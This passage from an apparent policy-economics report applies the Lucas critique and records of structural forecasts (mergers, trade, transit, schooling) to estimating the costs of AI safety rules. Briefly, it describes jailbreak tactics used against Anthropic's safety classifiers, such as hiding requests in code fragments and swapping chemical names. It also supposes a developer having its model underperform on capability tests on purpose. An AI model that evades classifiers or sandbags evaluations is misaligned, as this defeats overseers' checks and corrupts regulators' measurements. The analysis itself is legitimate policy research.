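where β measures how strongly sellers respond to a better price for their own product. τ² is the variance of individual prices around the general level, and σ² is the variance of surprises in the general level.

Suppose β is 1 and the two variances are equal. Two points of unexpected inflation then raise output by 1 percent, and an economist with twenty years of such data will find a dependable relation between inflation surprises and output. If the government makes the two extra points permanent, people come to expect them and the gain disappears. If it instead makes inflation more erratic and σ² triples, sellers learn to respond less to rising prices, and the same two-point surprise raises output by only half a percent.

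Inflation and unemployment both rose in the United States during the 1970s. Lucas remarked that the estimated curves had roughly forecast the first phase of the inflation but missed the unfavourable shift that followed. Oil prices also jumped that decade and would have raised both inflation and unemployment anyway, so the period was not a clean test.

### Classifiers that became cheaper

In AI safety, the closest example of such a shift is the change in how much compute screening takes. Anthropic guards some of its models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. A prototype resisted attack but used a lot of compute and refused too many harmless requests. The improved version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model and cut the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 86 percent to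 4.4 percent. A year later, the system in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* added about 1 percent to compute.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps in between. The researchers paid people to attack each design and counted the serious weaknesses.

| Design | Compute for screening (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses per million attempts |
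|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100 | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 8.9 |
| Small classifier for everything, larger one for suspicious exchanges | 27.8 | 8.8 |
| Probe for everything, classifier for suspicious exchanges | 3.5 | 5.1 |

The probe in the last design is a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while writing an answer, so it adds almost no computation. It passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to the classifier.

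An economist who had seen only the first two designs would have concluded that roughly halving the weaknesses takes 50 percent more compute. Extrapolating to the last design's safety level gives a cost of about 200 on the table's scale, but the actual cost is 3.5. The safety levels are uncertain because the attackers found only 13, 2, 5 and 1 serious weaknesses in the four designs, but the fall in cost is far too large for this uncertainty to change the conclusion.

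The drop from 23.7 to 1 percent isn't quite a like-for-like comparison, because the first figure is a share of the compute for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second is a share of the compute for Claude Opus 4.0. Opus 4.0 is a larger model, so the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to its compute. The table avoids this problem by comparing the screening systems with each other, and shows a 29-fold reduction.

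Some of the reduction might have happened without pressure to screen more traffic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report that a newer model and more efficient software cut the larger classifier's cost by two thirds. The new designs, though, took deliberate work, which the team had reason to do because the expense of the 2025 system had limited where Anthropic could use it. No law required the screening, but the company's policy allows it to release its more dangerous models only with adequate safeguards.

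### How coverage changes the technology

A developer has more reason to make screening cheap when it screens more traffic. Assume that the improvement from 23.7 to 1 percent costs a one-time 5 percent of a year's compute. This 5 percent is invented, because Anthropic has not published what the research cost. The improvement saves 22.7 percent of the compute for whatever traffic the developer screens, so it pays for itself within a year if the screened share exceeds

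5 / 22.7 = 22 percent.

The next table gives the cost of screening as a percentage of all the compute for running models.

| Share of traffic screened | Old classifiers | New classifiers, first year | New classifiers, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 5.1 | 0.1 |
| 22% | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 11.9 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 23.7 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

A developer that screens 10 percent of its traffic and looks one year ahead keeps its old classifiers. It records a cost of 2.4 percent, and an economist who multiplies by ten will predict that a rule requiring it to screen all traffic would cost 23.7 percent. But under that rule the developer would pay to improve the classifiers, so the forecast would be four times too high in the first year and 24 times too high after that. Regulators in other industries have sometimes overestimated the cost of a rule for the same reason.

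As with the tax credit, the answer depends on how long developers expect the rule to last. Over three years, the improvement pays for itself at 7 percent of traffic, so a developer at 10 percent would already have made it.

A structural model could include the decision to improve the classifiers, but the economist would need to know how much compute the improvement requires and how well it works. Data from a developer that has never tried it contain neither number, but they can help bound the first. If the developer knows it could reduce the classifiers' compute overhead to 1 percent and still declines at 10 percent coverage, the improvement must require more than the 2.27 percent of compute it would save in a year. Full coverage would then use between 3.3 and 23.7 percent of compute in the first year. In early 2025, though, nobody knew that 1 percent was possible, so even this wide range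 would have relied on a guess.

### When the cheap methods run out

A forecast based on the present system can also be far too low. The newest classifiers add only 1 percent to compute because the probe clears about 94 percent of traffic by itself. Suppose a stricter rule covered a subject such as computer security, where harmless and harmful requests look much alike, and the probe had to pass half of all traffic to the classifier. The classifier accounts for nearly all the added compute, so the overhead would rise about ninefold, to 9 percent.

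Attackers also adapt. In two months of testing, 183 participants failed to find a universal jailbreak for Anthropic's prototype, meaning one that works on every forbidden question. Anthropic later opened the improved version to the public for a week. It held for five days, and then four people got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Attackers later hid requests in fragments of code or had the model replace chemical names with harmless words, and Anthropic built its next design to stop both methods.

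If a rule requires a developer to install a particular classifier, attackers' ingenuity affects how much safety the rule provides but not what it costs. If the rule instead requires a result, such as having no known universal jailbreak, the developer must keep spending as attackers improve. An economist who measured the cost of this second kind of rule in its first week, before attackers improved, would underestimate it.

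### Adapting to the capability measure

A rule can also change what a test score means. Suppose a model's score is its real ability plus a bonus from practising for the test. Before the rule, ability is 60 and the bonus is 5, so the score is 65. The rule lowers ability to 56.

| How the developer responds | Bonus | Score | Measured loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepares as before | 5 | 61 | 4 | 4 |
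| Practises more, to reassure customers | 8 | 64 | 1 | 4 |
| Stops practising, to show that the rule is harmful | 0 | 56 | 9 | 4 |

If the government promised to relax the rule whenever scores fell by more than 5 points, a developer would have a reason to stop practising for the tests. This behaviour wouldn't show up in past scores, because the developer had no such reason before the promise. The government could protect the measure by using questions that developers haven't seen, and by not basing any decisions on the scores it uses to estimate the cost. Unseen questions would remove most of the score gain from practice, but a developer could still tell its model to do badly on purpose.

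### Whether structural models escape

Lucas's remedy was to estimate how θ depends on λ. Economists have mostly tried to do this by modelling people's preferences and firms' technology, whose "deep" parameters are supposed to stay the same when policy changes. In monetary policy, this approach led to dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which represent the whole economy through the choices of households, firms and the government.

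This remedy is hard to apply to the classifiers. Lucas noted that technological change also shifts parameters, and thought that random drift probably described those shifts well. But if developers invent cheaper classifiers because a rule makes them screen more traffic, the technology depends on λ. A model that treats the technology as a deep parameter then repeats the mistake Lucas criticized, because it assumes that the rule doesn't affect the technology.

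Estimates of preferences and technology may change with policy even when the preferences and technology themselves are constant. Cogley and Yagihashi (2011), in *Are DSGE Approximating Models Invariant to Shifts in Policy?*, point out that the estimates are invariant only if the model is correctly specified, and every DSGE model is an approximation. Chang, Kim and Schorfheide, in *Labor-Market Heterogeneity, Aggregation, and the Policy-(In)variance of DSGE Model Parameters*, demonstrated the problem by simulating an economy of many different households under several tax and spending policies, then fitting a model with a single typical household to the data. The estimated preferences and technology changed with the policy, although those in the simulated economy did not. The resulting errors in predicting policy effects were large compared with the model's stated uncertainty.

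The same thing can happen with two AI developers of equal size, A and B. Suppose that losing 10 percent of compute lowers A's research output by 3 percent and B's by 7 percent. If both lose 10 percent, the industry's output falls by 5 percent, so an economist who models one typical developer estimates that output falls by 0.5 percent for each 1 percent of compute lost. A rule that takes 10 percent from B alone removes 5 percent of the industry's compute and 3.5 percent of its output, or 0.7 percent for each 1 percent of compute. The typical developer's technology seems to have changed, even though neither company's has. Modeling the two separately solves this problem but requires data on each.

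A model with such errors can still be useful. In Cogley and Yagihashi's example, the central bank used a model with the wrong Phillips curve and still got good guidance from it. Yagihashi (2011) tested a model that omits part of the credit channel, the link between banks and the economy. The model's parameters shifted a great deal when the inflation target changed, but the shift did little additional harm to welfare. Likewise, a legislator could choose the right safety floor using a model whose parameters are somewhat wrong, provided the errors don't change which floor looks best.

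Replacing the structural model with machine learning doesn't avoid the critique. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, trained neural networks to predict how simulated economies develop. The networks did well under familiar conditions, but in rare, extreme conditions their errors were up to about 40 times as large. When a new policy rule led the economy into unfamiliar conditions, training on simulations that included other policy rules cut the errors by a factor of 10 to 280. But structural models also generated the test data, so these results depend on the structural model being right, which is in doubt for AI safety rules.

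### How much the critique matters in practice

In *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, Ericsson and Irons (1995) collected the articles in a large citation index that cited Lucas's paper and found virtually no empirical evidence for the critique. Many of the relevant studies tested for "super exogeneity", which means they checked whether an estimated relation stayed the same when the process behind policy changed, and they found that it often did.

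One explanation is that the test is weak. *Testing for the Lucas Critique* (Lindé, 2001) simulated an economy built so that the critique mattered, and the test still failed to detect it in samples of realistic size. *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (Lubik and Surico, 2006) found that a change in policy can alter the size of the economy's random fluctuations, and that tests that assume a constant size tend to miss the shift in the parameters.

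Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, offers a different explanation, which is that past changes in policy were too small to matter much. In one of his models, where people give moderate weight to the future, the effect of interest rates on output is

−0.05 / (0.905 + 0.05g),

where g measures how strongly the central bank responds to output. Doubling g from 0.5 to 1 changes the effect from −0.054 to −0.052, which no one could detect in real data. Rudebusch also argues that Lindé's simulated economy was a poor match for the real one.

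Some studies did find shifts. Alogoskoufis and Smith's *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique* used British data from 1857 to 1987 and American data from 1892 to 1987. Wage equations changed substantially when the behaviour of inflation changed, above all when countries left the gold standard in 1914 and when the Bretton Woods exchange-rate system broke down in the late 1960s. Blanchard's *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation* covered the years after October 1979, when the Federal Reserve turned sharply against inflation. The Phillips curve showed little direct effect until at least 1982, but the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates shifted considerably. This may be because bond traders can revise their expectations in a day, while many wages stay fixed for years.

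An AI rule might also affect some decisions long before others. Investors and chip buyers could respond as soon as a bill looked likely to pass, while research teams might take years to change their methods. An economist who compared the year before the law took effect with the year after would miss both the early and the late responses.

Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, tested whether structural models are more stable than the models Lucas criticised. They fitted small models of inflation and output to American data from 1966 to 1997 and checked whether the parameters changed after 1979. The table gives the probability of shifts at least as large as those observed if the parameters had stayed constant.

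| Model | Probability |
|---|---|
| Backward-looking, based on past values only | 35% |
| Forward-looking, with persistent shocks | 0.15% |
| Forward-looking, simple version | Practically zero |

The models with deep parameters were the unstable ones, but they were also poor models to begin with. The simple version's predictions of inflation had a correlation of −0.75 with actual inflation even in the years used to estimate it, and only its constants had shifted detectably. The evidence that the backward-looking model was stable is also weaker than it appears in the table. When Estrella and Fuhrer estimated the date of the break from the data, the model's probability in the stability test fell to 1.9 percent. They conclude that economists should test every model for stability before using it to evaluate policy, whatever theory it comes from.

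That advice is hard to follow for AI safety rules, because a stability test needs data from before and after a policy change. Rudebusch's explanation also gives little reason to expect stability here, because it depends on policy changes being small, and the 25 percent rule would multiply the example developer's safety share by five.

### Small changes and measured surprises

Eric Leeper and Tao Zha argued in 2003 that a modest policy change may not alter people's behaviour, because it looks like the ordinary variation they already expect. In that case, an economist can still use the old parameters. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, show how easily a plan can become too large to count as modest. They calculated the interest rates that would have best stabilised the American economy over eight quarters from the start of 2006. To follow that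 path, the Federal Reserve would have had to deliver large surprises for several quarters in a row, and people would probably have realised that policy had changed.

For AI, one could compare a proposed change with how much safety shares usually vary. If a developer's share normally moves by about 2 points a year, a rise from 5 to 7 percent is ordinary, but a rise from 5 to 25 percent is ten times the usual movement. The argument is weaker for laws than for interest rates, because developers know when a law changes and may have spent months lobbying over it.

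Small changes might also be safe in AI because adapting has fixed costs. In the classifier example, raising coverage from 10 to 15 percent leaves the old technology in place, so economists can still predict the cost correctly from the old data. But a rise from 20 to 25 percent crosses the 22 percent threshold. An economist who doesn't know where the threshold is can't be sure that a change is small enough, and can't add up the effects of small changes to predict the effect of a large one.

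Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf proposed a method in 2023 that can handle large changes. In many economic models, people care about the path they expect policy to take, not the rule that produces it. If economists have measured how people respond to several distinct surprises, including news about future policy, they can combine those responses to reproduce the path under a new rule, without estimating any deep parameters.

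Here is how it would work for a two-year safety rule, with invented numbers for the capability lost.

| Change in the required safety share | Loss this year | Loss next year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point this year only, by surprise | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 point next year only, announced now | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 5 points in both years, announced now | 2.0 | 0.5 |

The last row is five times the sum of the other two. An economist who measured only the unannounced change would predict a loss of 1.5 in each year, or 3.0 in total instead of 2.5, by failing to account for the developer's chance to prepare.

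The method needs measured surprises, and AI has none of the right kind because no safety floor is in force. Changes that developers choose don't count, because of the simultaneity problem. Evidence is thin even for monetary policy, although central banks have changed interest rates for decades. Kitagawa and Martinalli had three measured types of surprise for their eight-quarter plan, so they could control the expected path at only some dates.

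The method also assumes that a change ten times as large has ten times the effect. This fails in the classifier example, where going from 10 to 100 percent coverage raises the first-year cost from 2.4 to 6 percent, while a proportional response would raise it to 24 percent. Measuring only changes in the share would also miss the effect of the 25 percent rule's publication requirement.

A government could create some of the missing evidence by phasing the rule in. It might raise the minimum share by 2 or 3 points at a time, choose the date of each rise by lottery, and give a year's notice of some rises and a month's notice of others. Lucas thought that people's responses are predictable only when they understand the rule that policy follows, so the government should announce the lottery and the final target in advance. He doubted that anyone could accurately assess the American investment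 credit of 1962, because it was new and no one knew what rule firms thought the government was following. The first developers to face a safety floor would be in the same position as those firms, so data from the early steps would partly reflect their guesses about whether the later steps would happen.

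## How structural forecasts have fared when checked

If a government phased in a safety floor, economists could compare the effects of each step with their models' forecasts. Economists have not yet had that chance with AI safety rules, but they have checked structural forecasts of the effects of mergers, tariffs, school subsidies and a new railway. Some forecasts were nearly exact, while others would have led a regulator to the wrong decision.

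### Why a good fit proves little

The easiest check is whether a model reproduces the data used to estimate it, but models that pass can still give very different forecasts. In *Does Merger Simulation Work?*, Björnerstedt and Verboven (2013) fitted two versions of a demand model to 14 years of Swedish painkiller sales. One explained 98.3 percent of the variation in its measure of sales and the other 97.2 percent. Simulating the same merger gave a price increase of 34 percent with the first version and 12.9 percent with the second.

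Like Gan's model of racing AI developers, many trade models fit because they have enough free parameters. Adão, Costinot and Donaldson (2024) write in *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test* that trade economists usually add parameters until the model matches the data exactly. Statistical tests of a model's assumptions don't help much either. Weinberg and Hosken (2008) point out in *Using Mergers to Test a Model of Oligopoly* that every model simplifies, so with enough data such a test will reject any model, including a useful one. They find a model far more convincing when it predicts outcomes that weren't used to estimate it.

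| Check | What the economist does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advance forecast | Publishes the forecast before the policy changes | Other things may change at the same time |
| Hidden treatment group | Estimates the model on people without the policy, then predicts the behaviour of people with it | Few policies come with a suitable comparison group |
| Look back | Estimates the model on old data after the change, then compares its forecast with the outcome | The economist can try several models and report the best |

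A test on new outcomes can still be too easy if those outcomes are closely related to the data used to estimate the model. Adão and colleagues showed this with a simulated economy and a trade model that was wrong about how imports respond to tariffs. When the simulated researcher took a key parameter from earlier literature, a simple test detected the error about half the time. When the researcher instead estimated the parameter from the same tariff changes that the test used, the simple test rarely detected the error, although the model was just as wrong about national income. A test designed to avoid this overlap still detected the error about half the time.

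### Commuters, parents and pupils

Weinberg and Hosken call Daniel McFadden's forecast for BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, probably the best-known test of a structural model. McFadden's team surveyed commuters in 1972, before they could use BART, and estimated a logit model of how they chose between cars and buses. In the model, the value of each way of travelling is a weighted sum of features such as its cost and the time spent riding, walking and waiting. The team could therefore estimate BART's value by applying the same weights to its expected fares and times.

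The team then predicted how the same people would travel in 1975. They forecast that BART would carry 6.3 percent of trips to work, and the actual share was 6.2 percent. The official forecast had been 15 percent. McFadden said in his Nobel lecture that the team had been lucky to come so close, given the margin of error. But even a forecast of 8 or 9 percent would have been much better than the official one.

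PROGRESA, a Mexican programme, paid mothers if their children attended school. The government introduced it by lottery in 320 of 506 villages. In a 2006 study, Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin held back the treatment group's results and estimated a model of parents' decisions about schooling and family size using only data from before the payments began. Nobody in those data had received a subsidy, but children's wages varied. Because a child who goes to school gives up a wage, a payment for attending should have about the same effect on parents as an equal fall in what the child could earn.

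The predicted effects on school attendance were close to those in the experiment. Todd and Wolpin then used the model to estimate whether a different set of payments would work better, which the experiment couldn't show. Most children already attended the early grades, so the model predicted better results from moving money to the later ones. The match with the experiment makes this prediction more credible but doesn't test it, because no village received the alternative payments.

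Weinberg and Hosken mention a similar test that did not involve an experiment. Michael Keane and Wolpin estimated a model of women's work, marriage and childbearing using data from American states with high welfare benefits, then used it to predict behaviour in states with low benefits. Weinberg and Hosken report that this study and several like it found their models useful. Researchers whose models failed may have been less eager to publish, so this record is probably too favourable.

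Parag Pathak and Peng Shi had less room for this because they published their predictions before Boston changed which public schools each family could apply to in 2014. The city had asked for forecasts of several plans. Pathak and Shi predicted how far pupils would travel, what access they would have to good schools and how many would get no place. In one of the two grades they examined, a simple rule of thumb did as well as the structural models.

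Most of the inconsistency came from a wrong forecast of who would apply, which the models needed as an input. When Pathak and Shi put in the actual applicants, the structural models predicted families' choices and the outcomes the city cared about better than the rule of thumb did. This suggests that the models had captured families' preferences fairly well. Boston could not benefit from this accuracy when it chose a plan, because nobody could know in advance who would apply.

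### Mergers and the behaviour of firms

In all these cases, many people chose from a list of options, and no one's choice affected the others much. An AI safety rule would apply to a few companies that watch one another closely, so mergers are a closer comparison. Since the 1990s, competition authorities have used structural models to forecast the effects of mergers.

A merger simulation starts with an estimate of how many customers each product loses when its price rises, and where they go. The economist then assumes a form of competition, usually Bertrand competition, in which each firm sets its prices to maximize profit given its rivals' prices. Under this assumption, the economist can infer what each product costs to make from the prices before the merger. Finally, the economist puts the merging firms' products under one owner in the model and solves for the new prices.

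Suppose products A and B each earn $5 per sale, and a higher price for A would drive away 100 customers, 40 of whom would buy B. If A's maker doesn't own B, it loses $500 of profit on those customers. If it also owns B, it gets $200 back, so it has more reason to raise the price. The forecast depends on the demand model's estimate that 40 customers would switch to B, and on the assumption that nothing else about the firms' behaviour changes.

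The table compares the forecasts with the outcomes for several mergers.

| Merger | Forecast price rise | Actual price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Five mergers of US airlines, 1980s | At least 3 to 7 percent, depending on the demand model | 7 to 30 percent |
| Pennzoil and Quaker State motor oil | Usually under 5 percent | 4 and 8 percent, relative to store brands |
| Log Cabin and Mrs. Butterworth syrup | Usually 5 to 20 percent | None |
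| AstraZeneca's and GlaxoSmithKline's painkillers in Sweden | 34 percent | 42 percent, or 35 percent relative to rivals |

Peters (2006), in *Evaluating the Performance of Merger Simulation*, studied airline mergers and concluded that standard simulations generally did not forecast prices accurately. He then added post-merger information to the model and measured how much of the error each addition explained. Most of the remaining error came from the supply side. He attributed it in an earlier version of the study to changes in costs or in how the airlines competed, and in the published paper he emphasizes departures from the assumed form of competition. For instance, the airlines may have competed less fiercely once there were fewer of them.

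Weinberg and Hosken studied a merger of motor oil brands and a merger of syrup brands because both seemed ideal for simulation: the industries were mature, with few brands and simple products. Yet the simulations wrongly predicted a larger price rise for syrup than for motor oil. In most versions of the model, a regulator who blocked any merger with a forecast price rise above 5 percent would have stopped the harmless syrup merger and allowed the one that raised the price of motor oil. Weinberg and Hosken note that Peters's simulations also reversed the order of the airline mergers.

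Weinberg and Hosken then looked for the cause of the error. When they re-estimated demand with data from after the mergers, the forecasts hardly improved. A fall in costs of about 18 percent could explain the steady price of syrup, but this kind of syrup is mostly corn syrup and an artificial flavouring, and a merger would not make those so much cheaper. They found no obvious source of the error, and a regulator could not have detected it from the pre-merger data.

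The logit version of the syrup forecast also depended on an assumption about the size of the potential market, which the sales data did not show. A logit model requires an estimate of how many people might have bought syrup and didn't, because these non-buyers show how easily customers give up the product. Weinberg and Hosken first assumed a potential market of one serving per person a month. When they assumed one serving a week, the forecast price rise for the merging brands was 1.4 to 1.7 percent, and with one a day it was below 1 percent. Caoui's estimates of AI's value to users have a similar weakness, since they depend on how doing without AI is defined.

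### One forecast, eight answers

The Swedish forecast is more impressive because Björnerstedt and Verboven made it for the competition authority before the merger went ahead. The two companies were the only sellers of paracetamol, the most popular type of painkiller. A month after the merger, the price had risen sharply. On one popular product, the company cut the pack from 30 tablets to 20 but the price only from 41.5 to 38.5 kronor, which made each tablet 39 percent more expensive.

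But the report to the authority contained eight forecasts.

| Demand model and form of competition | No cost savings | Costs fall by 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred model, Bertrand competition | +34.0% | +4.7% |
| Preferred model, partial coordination | +28.4% | −0.1% |
| Alternative model, Bertrand competition | +12.9% | +1.6% |
| Alternative model, partial coordination | +16.1% | +9.0% |

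"Partial coordination" means that firms give some weight to their rivals' profits when setting prices. The authority approved the merger and wrote that the study showed no significant price increases, which was true only when the study assumed large cost savings. The authority also expected new competitors to enter once Sweden ended its state pharmacy monopoly, but few did. A forecast with this many versions can support almost any decision unless the forecaster says beforehand which version to believe.

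Björnerstedt and Verboven preferred one model because of evidence from outside the sales data. In the alternative model, a 1 percent price rise drove away about 12 percent of a typical product's buyers, compared with 2.7 percent in the preferred model. If customers were that sensitive, the gap between the companies' prices and costs would have been only 16 percent of the price. The preferred model implied 49 percent, which was much closer to the companies' own cost figures. An economist who models AI developers could likewise use a developer's accounts to reject versions that imply absurd profits.

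The average also hid some large errors. The model predicted that prices would rise by 21 percent for AstraZeneca's brands and 60 percent for GlaxoSmithKline's, but they rose by 43 and 46 percent. It predicted that rival makers of aspirin-type painkillers would raise prices by less than 1 percent, but they raised them by 11 percent. The published version, Björnerstedt and Verboven (2016), considers higher costs and partial collusion as explanations. The medicines regulator had required smaller packs at about the same time, which would have raised the cost per tablet, so part of the apparent success may be coincidence.

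Case studies like these can't establish how often simulations work. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Merger Simulations* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and colleagues, 2026) compared forecasts with outcomes for 101 mergers in packaged consumer goods. The simulations usually predicted larger price rises than occurred, but they were better than simpler methods, such as rules based on market concentration, at identifying the mergers with large price rises. The sample contains only mergers that went ahead. Authorities try to stop the ones they expect to do harm, so the overprediction might be smaller across all proposed mergers.

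Newer work tries to fix the supply side. *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (2025) replaces the assumption of Bertrand competition with a flexible model, estimated from data, of how firms set prices. For one merger, it predicted an average price rise of 2.2 percent, compared with 6.7 percent from the standard method and a measured rise of 2.9 percent. Most of the standard method's excess came from a few markets that were close to becoming monopolies, where it predicted rises of up to 40 percent. Regulators worry most about these markets, but past data contain the fewest cases similar to them.

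*Repositioning and market power after airline mergers* (2022) assumes that rival airlines can change their service as well as their fares after a merger. Its forecasts, based on data from 2006, match what happened after later mergers. A model of AI developers would also need to include responses other than price changes, since a rival could respond to a safety rule by changing only its research plans or release dates.

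### Trade agreements and tariffs

Trade models cover whole economies, so they have to predict how thousands of buyers and sellers affect one another. Economists usually calibrate them. *Quantitative Trade Models* (Kehoe, Pujolas and Rossbach, 2016) explains that the modeller takes a table of what each industry buys and sells in one year and chooses parameters that reproduce it. The model then computes new trade flows when tariffs change.

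Before the North American Free Trade Agreement took effect in 1994, several teams used such models to forecast its effects. Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, checked three of the most prominent models and found that they had drastically underestimated the growth in trade and missed much of how that growth differed between industries. Kehoe and colleagues later found that models of this type often predict industry-level results badly.

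Part of the cause lies in how calibration treats products that countries hardly traded before. Suppose the elasticity between domestic and imported goods is 5. Removing a 10 percent tariff then multiplies imports by about

1.1⁵ = 1.61,

whatever their starting level. A product with $100 million of imports gains $61 million, while a product with none gains nothing. In reality, trade grew a great deal in products with little or no previous trade. Kehoe concluded that the models needed a new mechanism to explain this, and that they also needed to account for changes in productivity.

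A calibrated model of AI developers would have the same limitation. If no developer now rents safety compute from another company or buys published safety research from a specialist, a model calibrated to present behaviour may exclude both options under the 25 percent rule too. It could then overstate the capability cost by leaving out a way to comply that sacrifices little capability.

Such models can also do well. In a talk summarised by the Dallas Fed, Kehoe gave the example of Spain's entry into the European Community. He and two colleagues had found that their model predicted the changes in Spain's economy well once they added, after the fact, that year's fall in oil prices and bad harvest. Correcting the inputs afterwards had also improved the predictions in Boston.

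Adão and colleagues argue that comparing forecasts with outcomes is often the wrong way to test a model, because an observed change combines the effect of the policy with the effects of everything else that happened. A model can estimate the policy's effect correctly and still make a poor forecast. The invented figures below illustrate this with the prices of four imports.

| Product | Tariff raised? | Predicted effect | Observed change | Difference |
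|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | +8 | +20 | +12 |
| 2 | Yes | +8 | −4 | −12 |
| 3 | No | 0 | +12 | +12 |
| 4 | No | 0 | −12 | −12 |

The correlation between prediction and observation is only 0.32. But the differences between them average zero both for the two products with higher tariffs and for the others, as we would expect if the model has the tariff's effect right and other events caused the rest. If the model had predicted +4 instead of +8, the correlation would still be 0.32, because it doesn't depend on the size of the predicted effect. The average difference for the two products with higher tariffs would be +4, which would reveal the mistake.

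Their test assumes that if the tariffs were unrelated to other shocks, the gap between observed and predicted changes should also be unrelated to the tariffs. They applied it to a well-known model of the trade war that began in 2018, which had put the loss to the United States at $7.2 billion, or 0.04 percent of national income. Across 24,193 prices and tariff revenues, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.04 with what happened. Yet the test found no significant relation between the gap and the tariffs (p = 0.52), and the estimated bias in the $7.2 billion estimate was small.

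Because a test can miss errors, Adão and colleagues also ran theirs on versions of the model with some key parameters changed, and it rejected those versions. It also rejected the original model for some of the outcomes. The test needs many separate policy changes to work well. The trade war supplied thousands of them, but a single safety floor for five to ten AI developers would not supply nearly as many.

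### Errors in the computation

A forecast can also go wrong even when the economist has good data and a sensible model. Many merger studies use a demand model in which tastes vary between buyers, and a computer has to search for the parameters that fit the data best. The program stops when no small change seems to improve the fit, but very different parameters may fit better.

In 2014, Christopher Knittel and Konstantinos Metaxoglou ran the same model on two famous datasets, on cars and breakfast cereal, using different search programs and starting points. The programs often stopped at points that were not solutions, and sometimes at solutions that were not the best. The estimates varied enough to change how sensitive buyers seemed to prices and how much consumers were predicted to lose from a hypothetical merger.

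Better software has since reduced the problem. Christopher Conlon and Jeff Gortmaker reported in 2020 that such false solutions appear rare when the data identify the parameters well and the researcher follows good numerical practice. When data are limited, as they are for AI developers, many sets of parameters fit almost equally well. An economist can at least run the search from many starting points and publish the spread of results.

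### The dispute over structural evidence

In 2010, Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke used mergers as an example in a wider argument against structural work. They credited the progress of labour and development economics to design-based studies, which are built around experiments or events that resemble experiments. They thought economists should learn what mergers do by comparing prices before and after actual mergers with prices in similar markets that had none. They criticised the "elaborate superstructure" of merger simulation and asked its users to show, at the very least, that its predictions are reasonably accurate.

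Aviv Nevo and Michael Whinston replied that before-and-after comparisons are useful but often unavailable. An authority judging a proposed merger may have no record of a similar one. The Swedish authority had none, since no two sellers of paracetamol had merged there before. Even a good record may mislead, because it covers only the mergers that authorities allowed. If those were mostly harmless, their average effect is a poor guide to the effect of a merger that looks harmful.

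Michael Keane argued that design-based studies also rely on theory, because interpreting an experiment or a natural event requires assumptions about how people behave. The main difference, in his view, is that a structural model states its assumptions openly. For example, a researcher who uses one state's AI law to predict the effect of a national law assumes that rivals and chip prices would respond the same way to both. That assumption is easy to miss because it isn't written into an equation.

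Both sides of the dispute wanted more comparisons of forecasts with outcomes, and the results since then don't clearly favor either side. Björnerstedt and Verboven point out that their forecast came from a fairly simple model, without the superstructure that Angrist and Pischke disliked, but the motor oil and syrup forecasts also came from simple models, and they failed. The design-based approach has no data on the effects of an AI safety rule until the rule is in force. But the minimum that Angrist and Pischke asked for still applies, and no structural model of AI developers has met it.

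### Which errors would be worst for a safety rule

The errors in these cases came from several sources, and each has a counterpart in a model of the 25 percent rule.

| Source of error | Where it occurred | Counterpart for the 25 percent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | The alternative model of Swedish painkillers | How many users leave when a model gets worse |
| Firms' behaviour and technology | Airlines; rival painkiller makers | Which uses of compute developers cut, and how rivals respond |
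| Missing responses | Products that North American countries hardly traded before | New ways to comply, such as renting safety compute |
| Inputs that shifted | Boston's applicants; Spain's harvest | Growth in compute and in AI's share of research |
| Computation | Demand for cars and cereal | The search for parameters with data on few developers |

A mistake about customers would probably change the estimated capability cost very little. In the earlier example, 1 percent more refusals delayed a developer by less than two days. Even if use fell ten times as much, the delay would be about 19 days. The mistake would matter more to an estimate of what users lose.

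Wrong inputs could cause larger errors. If compute doubles once a year instead of every six months, a given loss of compute causes twice the delay. But anyone can correct this error later by putting the true growth rate into the model, as Pathak and Shi did with Boston's applicants. Computational errors are also fairly easy to find, because another researcher can rerun the program.

Errors about developers' own behaviour look the most dangerous, because they could lead a legislator to expect a delay from a rule that speeds developers up. In Gan's simulations, the 25 percent rule can delay capability or bring it forward, depending on which uses of compute developers cut and whether they race. The merger studies add to this concern, because their models got firms' behaviour wrong more often than any other part.

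One encouraging precedent is Christian Rojas's study of a large increase in the American beer tax, described by Weinberg and Hosken. The tax raised every brewer's costs at once, as a safety rule might do to AI developers. Standard models of competition predicted the new prices well, and models of collusion did not. But brewers only had to decide what to charge, while AI developers would also have to decide what to research and how many chips to buy.

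Economists could test a model of how AI developers divide their compute before any safety rule exists. Robert Lucas suggested in 1980 that economists test their models on shocks whose effects are already known, and trust a model more on hard questions the more easy ones it gets right. For AI developers, suitable shocks might include a chip shortage, a new export control or a sudden fall in the price of cloud computing. If a model could not reproduce how developers divided their compute after a chip shortage, economists would have little reason to trust its predictions about a safety floor.

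Once a floor was in force, comparing capability alone would be a poor test. The running example's developer would lose about 1 point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than a tenth of a normal year's progress, so a small error in forecasting that progress would hide the whole effect. The forecaster should also publish predictions of more visible effects, such as changes in each developer's chip orders and in the compute it leaves for customers, which an auditor could check within a year.

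## Predicted and actual costs of past technical mandates

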